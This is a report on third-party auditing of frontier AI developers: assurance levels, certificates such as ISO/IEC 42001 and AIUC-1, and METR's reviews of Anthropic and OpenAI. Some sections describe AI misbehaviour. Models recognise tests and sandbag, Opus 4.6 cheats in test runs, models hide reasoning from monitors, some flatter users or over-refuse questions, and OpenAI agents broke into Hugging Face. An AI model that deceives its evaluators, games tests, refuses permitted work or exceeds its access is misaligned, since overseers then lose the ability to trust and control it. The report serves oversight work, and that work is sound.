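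| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; all safeguards removable; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions and incidents | Repeating some of the company's own tests; extensive attacks; checks for deliberate underperformance; confirming that the tested model is the deployed one | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
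| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models; full compute records; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring; research on the models' inner workings; reviewing major decisions as managers make them | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties; compromised hardware suppliers | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; short-notice visits and interviews | Several independent audit teams; physical tests of hardware; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Evasion methods that nobody foresaw; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

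AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each side assumes the other will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need such audits to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a leading developer, and a shortage of auditors is likely to be the bigger obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, and AI companies can offer the best of them much higher salaries.

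The boundary between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is slightly unclear because an AAL-1 auditor already has some of what the paper's glossary counts as gray-box access.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They suggest counting a company as "leading" if any system it produced in the past year was within three months of the state of the art at the time. They leave open which companies should eventually reach the higher levels.

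Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing whole companies, but the minimum they recommend, AAL-1, fits awkwardly with that argument. An AAL-1 audit normally covers one system for a few weeks, and the auditor mostly takes the company's word about everything else. The auditor is therefore exposed to most of the errors they warn about. They accept that such an audit reveals fairly little about the company as a whole, and that some other professions would not call it an audit. They include it because it gives the public better evidence than self-assessment, and because a few outside reviews had already shown that it was possible.

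### Whether AAL-2 was ready in 2026

The estimate of early to mid-2026 was conditional on the field investing in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. In September 2026 GovAI wrote that third-party evaluators had mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. AAL-2 also requires internal records and interviews with staff.

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the testing organisation METR, came closer to AAL-2 than earlier tests. It went beyond public products to assess the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, but its assessment window was one month, and AAL-2 requires several. By September, company leaders had promised outside evaluators access like that of an employee. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promise but warned that it might achieve little if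 evaluators got too little access, money or influence over decisions.

AAL-2 audits therefore did not become normal practice by the middle of 2026. It is less clear whether they were feasible, because a developer and an auditor might have managed one if they had tried. However, the standard methods were late. Jefferson Public Radio reported in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that California's governor had asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit.

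This makes the dates for the higher levels look optimistic, since they also assumed that large investments would begin soon. Research has started. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on technical ways to produce evidence about how a model was trained and deployed, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by co-host FAR.AI.

### One claim at four levels

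Suppose a developer claims that its model's safeguards prevent it from giving anyone substantial help with a biological weapon. To make the claim precise, the auditor first needs to know whose abilities the company has in mind, how much help counts as substantial, and how hard an attacker might try. Brundage and colleagues complain that companies' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify. Assume that this company defines substantial help as making a biology graduate much more likely to succeed than he would be with the internet alone.

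An **AAL-1** audit lasts a few weeks. The auditor switches off the filters and asks the model her own confidential questions about dangerous biology to get a first idea of what it knows. Then she switches the filters back on and tries to get the same answers. She also reads the company's description of its safeguards and interviews the people in charge of them. If she finds nothing, she can report that several weeks of testing produced no substantial help. She has to take the company's word that customers get the same model and filters, and that no other version has weaker filters. An attacker with more skill or time might still succeed.

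At AAL-2, the auditor spends several months repeating some of the company's biological tests and checking whether the scores match those the company reported. She can look for signs that it selected favourable results and left out unfavourable ones. She also compares the tested model with the one customers use, and checks the records to see whether managers followed their own rules before releasing it. Logs of past incidents may show that users have already got around the filters. However, she examines only samples and must assume that the rest is similar. If a team had secretly trained a second model on virus research, she would probably not discover it.

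At **AAL-3**, the auditor now has the weights and can train the model further to find out what knowledge lies behind its refusals. She can also ask about every other version of the model. If managers exempt a vaccine laboratory from the biological filter, for example, she can review that decision as they make it and ask who will have access. She examines how the company protects the weights, because a stolen copy would make the filters irrelevant. Compute records let her rule out a large undisclosed training run. She still relies on sound monitoring equipment and on at least one of the auditors being honest and competent.

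At **AAL-4**, several teams check the same claim without sharing tools or suppliers. They inspect data centres without warning and test chips for tampering. They could detect even a fairly small hidden job, such as an unfiltered copy of the model that answers biological questions for a few insiders. Some of the auditors would probably need security clearances, because governments keep much of what they know about biological threats secret. The auditors must still trust mainly that nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat.

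None of the four levels removes doubt about how well the tests predict real-world risk. An auditor can't ask volunteers to build a weapon with the model's help, so she relies on written questions and harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the steps involved. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings tested. An AAL-4 auditor could be almost certain that the company ran its biological tests honestly and still not know how well they predict what a graduate with bad intentions could do with the model's help.

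### How long a conclusion stays valid

If a company replaces its biological filter three days after an auditor signs her report, the report still accurately describes the old filter, but customers use a new one she has never tested.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check different things at different intervals. Management structures and safety culture change slowly, so an annual or half-yearly review may be enough. A new training run, a release or a serious incident should trigger its own review. Filters, settings and the model's behaviour can change from one day to the next, so only automatic monitoring can keep up.

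Under "live certification", a material change lowers the certificate's grade or adds a warning until the auditor has looked again. The company is supposed to tell the auditor about planned changes in advance.

Deciding which changes are material enough to require a review is the hard part. Financial auditors have rules of thumb for how large an error must be to matter, but AI has no agreed equivalent. The auditor will never finish if every adjustment triggers a review, but if only a new model does, the company can weaken a filter without losing its certificate.

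An auditor can't depend entirely on the company to report changes either. Researchers are developing "fingerprints" that reveal through the ordinary interface whether someone has altered a model's weights. The auditor in the example needs to detect changes such as a new filter or a revised system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. According to Brundage and colleagues, there has been little research on whether fingerprinting methods can also detect these changes.

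A less technical solution is to keep auditors inside the company, as US regulators do at large banks and nuclear power plants. GovAI recommends continuous assessment of this kind, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Because a developer may well release a new model between reports, GovAI also asks for clear escalation mechanisms so that evaluators can raise urgent problems at once.

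### A high level does not mean a safe company

The levels describe how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 auditor might conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. The company could still advertise that it had "achieved AAL-3", and many customers would probably take this as evidence that its safeguards were good.

Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its conclusion and any reservations separately from the level. But their examples are mostly favourable, because they expect companies to fix problems before the auditor publishes. Fixing problems first is good for safety, but it could make published audits look alike. A company that repaired ten serious faults in the final week might get the same conclusion as one that had none. Auditors could prevent this by listing the problems they found at the start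 as well as those that remained at the end.

The lack of pass marks is a more serious gap. An auditor can measure how often people get dangerous biological answers past a filter, but she needs a threshold to decide whether one success in a thousand attempts is acceptable. The company's own policy may be too lax to use for this, and existing laws mostly require developers to have a safety policy without specifying what it must achieve.

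Brundage and colleagues reply that auditing and standard-setting are separate tasks, and that auditors can start with companies' own policies, the law and good practice while better criteria develop. They mention, without endorsing it, a proposal for governments to set the maximum acceptable risk and leave private bodies to work out how to stay below it. Separating the tasks makes sense, since accountants also audit against rules that others wrote, but those rules existed in detail before anyone relied on the audits. Two competent auditors of a frontier AI company could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether it had followed good practice.

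If a standard sets detailed criteria, a company may learn to pass the specified tests without becoming safer, and the tests soon go out of date. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals stable and let auditors revise the methods often. They also suggest measuring how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, which would at least show how much an audit's conclusion depends on the choice of auditor.

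That choice matters more when auditors compete for clients. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* argues that a market of auditors will always put speed and cost above safety. Scholl's example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash, when a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. The article is about government-licensed verifiers, but the same pressure would exist under the assurance levels. Brundage and colleagues require someone other than the audited company to pay only from AAL-3 upwards, which is above both levels they currently recommend. For AAL-2 they rely on accreditation, waiting periods between jobs, published contract terms and a broad client base. These rules are sensible, but auditors in Gujarat were also certified and subject to compulsory rotation, and they still reported false readings.

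### When a model recognises a test

Since 2025, developers and outside testers have reported models whose written reasoning mentions that a situation looks like a test, and which sometimes behave better as a result. This makes it harder for auditors to assume, as they usually do, that a model behaves in a test roughly as it does elsewhere. In a test of biological knowledge, the concern is "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly and so looks less dangerous than it is.

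The assurance levels address sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities, less well than they address dishonest companies. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's honesty. But a sandbagging model would also mislead its developer, so even an honest company could pass on a false result. AAL-1 offers weak protection against this. The auditor can read the model's chain of thought for signs that it has detected the test, but the chain of thought may omit things that affect the model's answers. Brundage and colleagues make investigating sandbagging part of the auditor's work only from AAL-2, where the auditor can use some of the model's internals.

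Several proposed precautions would make audit tests more reliable. Tests should resemble real use as closely as possible, and auditors should keep their questions secret. Companies should promise not to train on the questions, and auditors can plant recognisable data among them to check later whether a company broke that promise. An auditor with access to a model's weights can also train the model on a few similar problems. If its score then rises by more than such brief training could explain, the model had probably been performing below its ability.

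These precautions make sandbagging harder, but they can't rule it out. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought there were "at least a few months" before AI systems could scheme in sophisticated ways to undermine an audit, and said auditors would eventually need much stronger techniques. That minimum period has now passed. Until such techniques exist, a good result on a behavioural test gives less assurance than its AAL suggests, especially when the auditor could not examine the model's internals.

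### The security risks of deep access

An auditor with more access is a more valuable target for thieves and spies. Someone who knows exactly how a biological filter works can also defeat it more easily. Arms inspectors have long faced this problem, since the details that would prove a country's compliance are often military secrets. Brundage and colleagues call it the "transparency-security trade-off", a term from arms control.

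Companies can partly protect their secrets by checking auditors' backgrounds, having them work on site or on company laptops, and dividing the secrets among several people. GovAI argues that assessments inside a company can combine deeper access with stronger security controls. But if one auditor sees only the filters and another only the weight storage, neither may notice a weakness that depends on both. A lead auditor who sees everything avoids this problem but becomes a very attractive target.

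The auditor also has to keep her tests secret from the company, because if it could watch them, it could prepare the model for them next time. Her questions about pathogens may be dangerous in themselves, so she can't simply give them to the company to run.

Technology may eventually protect both sides. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software called PySyft on secure hardware that let each party keep its material hidden from the other, but so far only with small models that no customer uses. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else, might let a company show that it had not changed its model since the audit without disclosing the weights. Such proofs still take too much computing power for frontier models. Until these methods become practical, white-box audits will depend on people whom the company trusts with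 its most valuable secrets and the public trusts to be independent.

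## Certificates already on sale: ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 and their limits

Nobody yet sells audits at the higher assurance levels, but a company can already buy a certificate from an outside body. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. AIUC-1 covers AI agents, which take actions such as issuing refunds or changing files as well as answering questions.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

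ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), it was the first international standard to set requirements for an AI management system. ISO (2025) defines such a system, roughly, as the policies, objectives and processes with which an organisation provides, develops or uses AI. It would include, for example, the rules on who may approve a release and what staff must do after an incident.

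*CEDAR-42001* (2026) lists the subjects of the standard's main clauses: the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. An annex adds a reference set of AI controls. ISO's standards for quality management and information security have the same structure, so a company that already follows them will find much of this familiar.

The company must assess its AI risks and the impact of any system that could seriously affect people or society. But the standard does not define which risks are unacceptable. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that the definition has to come from the context, a contract or the law. For a frontier developer with few legal limits on what it may release, it will mostly come from the developer's own policy.

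Certifiers follow a three-year cycle, which IAS (2021), a body that accredits certifiers, sets out in training slides on the general standard ISO/IEC 17021-1:

1. Application: the certifier checks whether it has the right staff and enough time, agrees the scope with the company and looks for threats to its own impartiality. It may decline the job.
2. Stage 1 audit: auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for the main audit.
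3. Stage 2 audit: they interview staff and sample records to see whether the company does what its documents describe. The company must deal with serious failings before it gets a certificate.
4. Surveillance: auditors return for shorter visits in the first and second years.
5. Recertification: they repeat the assessment in the third year, before the certificate expires.

Some frontier developers have certificates, including Anthropic, which announced one in January 2025. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 that covers four named services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models. A company can choose to certify only part of what it does, so a buyer needs to read the scope printed on the certificate.

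### Who checks the certifiers

National accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, which is a layer of oversight that New York's hiring-software audits never had. BSI was the first certifier that UKAS, the British accreditation body, accredited for this standard, and it also holds Dutch and American accreditations.

Accreditation bodies can now judge certifiers against ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1. The new standard covers conflicts of interest, the technical knowledge audit teams need, the use of outside experts, audit length, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. BSI says that a new certification market needs its own criteria for staff competence. However, ISO/IEC 42006 came out only in July 2025, after Anthropic and Amazon had obtained their certificates.

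The rules on audit length fit frontier AI poorly. ISO's final draft bases audit length on the number of people who work on the AI life cycle, then allows adjustments for other factors. Headcount is a sensible starting point for estimating how many interviews an auditor needs, but it is a poor measure of danger, because a small team can train a model far riskier than anything a large bank's AI department uses.

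The certificate also has limited legal value in Europe. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that ISO/IEC 42001 isn't a "harmonised" standard under the EU AI Act, so certification doesn't give a company a legal presumption that it complies with the Act. European standards bodies are drafting separate documents for that purpose, some of them based on ISO texts.

### How a dangerous model could pass

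Suppose a developer's written procedure requires staff to ask every new model 300 questions about dangerous biology. A committee may approve the release if the model answers fewer than 10% of them. Staff run the test, the model answers 4%, and the committee approves the release and records its reasons.

The certification auditor finds the procedure, the test results, the minutes and the training records of everyone involved. She also finds that a team once filed its results late, and that the company investigated and changed its deadlines. This is good evidence of a working management system, and the company gets its certificate.

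But the staff asked only direct questions. Anyone who rewords the questions as a school exercise gets useful answers to most of them. The 10% limit was also a guess. A good auditor would ask how the company chose its test and whether it ever reviews that choice, but she has no better limit to hold the company to. She also doesn't attack the model herself, which even an AAL-1 auditor would do.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise says a certificate attests that the organisation has a documented, audited process for identifying and treating AI risks, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *CEDAR-42001*, which deals with AI that controls physical machines, proposes that auditors leave the finding on the management system unchanged and add a separate diagnosis of the machine's own safety and security. The paper applies this method to the Cruise accident of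 October 2023, in which a robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit.

Certifiers defend process audits on practical grounds. DNV's *Navigating AI Governance and Assurance* argues that a structured approach makes a company think before it acts and keep assessing the outcomes. Auditors can already check whether a company follows such an approach, while experts still disagree about how to measure dangerous abilities.

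Process discipline also makes deeper tests possible. Without records of model versions and release decisions, an auditor can't confirm that the tested model is the one customers use or review the decision to release it. ISO/IEC 42006 also allows for the possibility that a body certifying an AI product will take an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate into account, to avoid testing the same things twice.

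This is a good argument for having a management system, but a weaker one for relying on the certificate. Certifying a product requires a set of requirements for it, and there are no agreed requirements for frontier models. Until someone writes them, a company could easily stop at the management system and present the certificate to customers as if it covered the model.

### AIUC-1 adds tests of the product

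The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, sells a certificate, AIUC-1, for the AI agent itself. The security executive Lenny Zeltser reviews it in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. They address threats such as unauthorised actions by the agent and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

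An accredited firm examines the vendor's policies and operational controls and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and repeats them every quarter between the annual audits. Schellman was the first accredited auditor, and BSI advertises the same audit service in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a Schellman auditor, describes thousands of simulated attacks on each agent and quarterly updates to the framework to address new threats.

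AIUC-1 answers part of the objection to ISO/IEC 42001, because testers do try to make the product fail. A quarterly retest also suits software that changes every week much better than a yearly surveillance visit does.

Zeltser finds several gaps in AIUC-1. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its systems to certify, and with which tools and data. The vendor also picks the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old rules. Documents alone can satisfy some of the controls in the safety and society areas, where one would expect to find catastrophic risk. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, and Zeltser advises buyers to also ask for the latest quarterly results.

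Most agents also run on a model that another company built. Tests of a customer-service agent may show that it won't give refunds to strangers, but they reveal little about whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited that model.

### A tester that also sells the insurance

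With ISO/IEC 42001, one organisation writes the standard, another audits the company and a third accredits the auditor. AIUC writes its standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser cites another critic, Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to the credit ratings that companies bought before 2008.

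AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes damage. This is a real advantage over an ordinary auditor, who may never lose money for being too lenient, but its size depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself. According to the podcast, the insurance comes through Lloyd's of London, where underwriters commonly share risks.

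The incentive is also much stronger for some harms than for others. An insurer can expect a claim if a certified agent leaks customer records. But if a model helped to start a pandemic, most of the victims would have no contract with anyone involved, and the damage would exceed the limit of any policy. Because that limit caps the insurer's loss, it has little financial reason to distinguish a large disaster from a global catastrophe.

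### Insurers as a source of demand

Insurers could push companies towards audits even without a law. AIUC's Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies". The article traces this tradition from Benjamin Franklin's mutual fire insurer to the laboratories that tested electric appliances and the crash-test standards that car insurers developed.

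Brundage and colleagues describe how this might work for AI. An insurer offers better terms to businesses that use audited models, those businesses come to prefer them, and developers seek audits to keep their customers. They cite AIUC's standard as an example of insurers treating audited and unaudited models differently. Two of the paper's co-authors work at AIUC.

Insurers have not settled whether they cover AI-related harms. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that some were moving to exclude these harms while others had begun to sell special AI cover. Exclusions often need government approval, which slows them down, and insurers with a strong market position may prefer to delay deciding. Many policies were written before anyone considered risks on this scale, so a business may not know whether its policy would pay.

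Brundage and colleagues want governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude AI claims. If regulators allow exclusions, businesses have to look for special cover, and its sellers will want evidence about the models. If regulators refuse, general insurers have to pay AI claims and gain a reason to want the same evidence.

The history of fire and car insurance is less encouraging for catastrophic risk, because insurers learned what made houses and cars safer from very large numbers of accidents, and no comparable record of AI catastrophes exists. Brundage and colleagues partly accept this point, and expect insurance to work best for operational risks from using AI and less well for the fundamentally uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

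### Public purchasers as a source of demand

A government that buys AI can require an audit in the contract. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the contract specify the assurance level, the risks to cover and the auditor's accreditation, with the strictest terms for areas such as health and defence. More generally, the certifier DQS reports that customers and procurement departments increasingly want documented AI governance.

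If a tender asks only for "an AI certificate", most vendors will buy the cheapest one that qualifies, which is unlikely to involve biological tests of the underlying model. But a purchaser that demands more audits than competent firms can deliver will encourage them to cut corners. Brundage and colleagues want regular public estimates of how much auditing the field can do, partly so that buyers can avoid demanding too much.

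Purchasing power also has little effect on some developers. Safe Superintelligence, for example, does not prioritise selling anything, so insurers and government customers have little leverage over it. Companies that do sell to governments could still keep their riskiest systems for internal use, which the contract would not cover.

### Standards for outside evaluators

The people who test models for dangerous abilities have begun to write their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum released one, AEF-1, at its launch in San Diego. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists staff of METR, RAND, AVERI and SecureBio among the speakers at the launch. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped write AEF-1 and has published an account of how it applies the standard.

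In an August 2025 report on a similar topic, the Frontier Model Forum mainly describes what its member companies do or are considering, and notes that prescribed standards do not yet exist.

| | AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Access | SecureBio asks for a version close to the one customers will get, and for one without filters or safety training. If its access was insufficient, its public report says so. | Assessors get the minimum information necessary, which varies with the purpose. They must first show that they can protect it. |
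| Independence | No funding may depend on the results. SecureBio discloses any funding, chooses its methods and controls the analysis. | Assessors need independence of judgment. Developers choose when to involve them and how deeply. |
| Publication | Developers may identify confidential business information for removal, but may not hide poor results. SecureBio states whether any cuts affect its conclusions. | Assessors should report results comprehensively. The report gives them no right to publish. |

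SecureBio goes further than AEF-1 in some respects. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report alongside the developer's, so that nobody can quote its findings out of context. It also keeps a set of test tasks that it shares with no one, and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the other tasks. A model that does much worse on the secret tasks may have learned the others in training.

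The main disagreement is about access. "Minimum necessary" is a normal security rule, and it is reasonable when the information could help someone build a weapon. But a developer that decides what is necessary can also control what the evaluator is able to find. SecureBio's rule doesn't force a company to give access, but readers learn when the company refused. By contrast, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's ISED, recommends publishing with as much transparency as possible by default.

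GovAI accepts security controls on evaluators who work inside a company, but warns that too much control over their access, notes or records could make their work less independent or less credible. It also suggests rotating evaluators, since people who return to the same company year after year may grow too comfortable with it.

OpenAI has also published recommendations, and points out a technical problem that any standard will have to address. Early evaluators could ask a model a question and grade the answer, but current models use tools and work through many steps. Two evaluators who give the same model different tools may therefore report very different abilities, so it matters that SecureBio discloses its tools and settings.

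These rules are voluntary, and accreditation for evaluators is still at an early stage, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Brundage and colleagues propose paying independent watchdogs to check, among other things, whether published assessments meet AEF-1. For now, evaluators that test models for dangerous biological capabilities mostly have to vouch for their own methods, even though certifiers that never test a model answer to a national accreditation body.

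## The first outside reviews of frontier AI companies

Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let outsiders examine parts of their safety work. METR carried out most of the reviews, and its reports describe what the reviewers saw and what the companies withheld from them or from the public.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

In October 2025 Anthropic published an assessment of "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might poison the training data of its successors or plant hidden weaknesses in code. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that this risk was very low, but not fully negligible, for the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer. This conclusion relied on the claims that Claude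 Opus 4 often failed at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while working on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about two months. The reviewers read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, samples of its test data, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that the model was not dangerously autonomous. They also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in a test.

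In response to one item on the list, Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, and then nobody can rely on its written reasoning to reveal them.

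The reviewers also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with what its staff knew. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other employees privately. METR completed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistency, but one employee is a weak check on a whole company's answers. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into its newer models.

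METR agreed that the sabotage risk was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims and recognise tests almost automatically, without writing anything down. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version lists three and nine, partly because Anthropic had improved its report. Publishing both counts was good practice, because readers could not otherwise tell how many problems Anthropic had fixed at the last minute.

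Anthropic removed some details from the public version, mostly about how it filters data, trains models and conducts research. METR compared the two versions and found the cuts justified on balance. It also told readers which of the removed details affected its conclusions, namely the computing estimates and some differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described in general terms what it had left out in those two areas.

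METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR had two weeks to produce its first draft, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version. METR thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little downside.

Although the reviewers again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, they had two major objections to Anthropic's argument. The first was that the company had relied on artificial test scenarios without studying in depth whether the model recognised them as tests. Some mild misbehaviour had already escaped these tests, so worse behaviour might have escaped them too. METR itself found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in exactly the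 same way.

Later research makes this objection more serious. Krywko reports an experiment by Transluce in which models gave slightly more cautious answers to people they took for employees of an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so a reviewer may find no sign of it in the chain of thought.

METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

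Some of Anthropic's private disclosures made METR more confident in Opus 4.6 but less confident in the report. For example, Anthropic told METR that a test of the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. METR found this mildly reassuring about the model, but now thought it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report also contained errors.

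METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers of an unreleased model would not have this evidence. In May, METR (2026) published a similar review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of models that automate AI research.

### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments

OpenAI planned to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b, after which anyone could train away the model's refusals and OpenAI could not withdraw it. Its researchers therefore tried to make the model dangerous themselves, by fine-tuning it for biology, chemistry and hacking, to see whether it could reach the "High" capability level in OpenAI's frontier AI framework. OpenAI concluded that it did not, even with robust fine-tuning.

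METR and other outsiders reviewed these experiments but did not repeat them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the computing infrastructure and expertise for such work. Reviewing a company's methods is therefore more practical, but the reviewers still depend on experiments that the company runs.

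METR (2025) received a draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of an older model that OpenAI had fine-tuned in a similar way. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it excluded the decision to publish the weights from the review. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, including five of the six that METR considered most urgent.

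The most important recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten experts on the other three biology tests, so ProtocolQA could decide whether a model counted as High. After METR asked for additional checks, OpenAI retested all the models on a corrected version of the test because the earlier version had overestimated performance.

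OpenAI only partly addressed the sixth urgent recommendation, which was to set out clear criteria for the High level. It first replied that it weighs several kinds of evidence together. Later it said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR could therefore help OpenAI measure the model better, but could not confirm that OpenAI had judged the results against thresholds set in advance.

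The threat model was also narrow. OpenAI had defined an attacker with limited resources, and did not ask METR to consider, for instance, a biology startup that might, without meaning any harm, make the model dangerous by retraining it extensively and then publish the result.

### The tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models with tests they had developed for their own. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models. An automated tester based on Claude held thousands of long, simulated conversations with the models, and another copy of Claude scored the conversations.

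OpenAI's o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best models on most of the tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic's researchers expected to help with clearly harmful requests, including requests about terrorist attacks. All the models except o3 had some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, and in extreme cases they encouraged delusional beliefs.

OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which prevented many false statements but also made them less useful.

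Neither company got much special access to the other's models. Both used the public developer interface with some filters relaxed, so a researcher with an ordinary account could have held similar conversations. Anthropic could not use tests that depended on reading the OpenAI models' private reasoning. The exercise was valuable mainly because each company brought tests that outsiders did not have. Bowman and colleagues say Anthropic has been releasing some of its testing materials for others to use.

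The results are not a reliable ranking, because each company knew its own models better and had designed its tests around them. They were also soon out of date, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the companies published on 27 August. A competitor has a commercial reason to look hard for faults, but if it expects to be tested in return, it also has a reason to be lenient.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1, the lowest of their assurance levels, as the peak of current practice, so by their account none of the 2025 reviews reached a higher level. METR's first review of Anthropic comes closest to their description of AAL-1. The reviewers read internal documents and questioned staff over about two months, but they mostly used existing test results, while an AAL-1 auditor would run their own tests. The gpt-oss review covered only one set of experiments, and the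 reciprocal tests were done with little more than public access.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood Research would assess the agents' behaviour. It had also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what had happened on the networks.

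METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI did not pay METR but gave it free use of its own models, worth roughly $400,000.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did and why. OpenAI chose the review period, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could not examine related incidents that had begun in May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response.

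Within these limits, OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke with them at some length. The investigators could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it after the incident.

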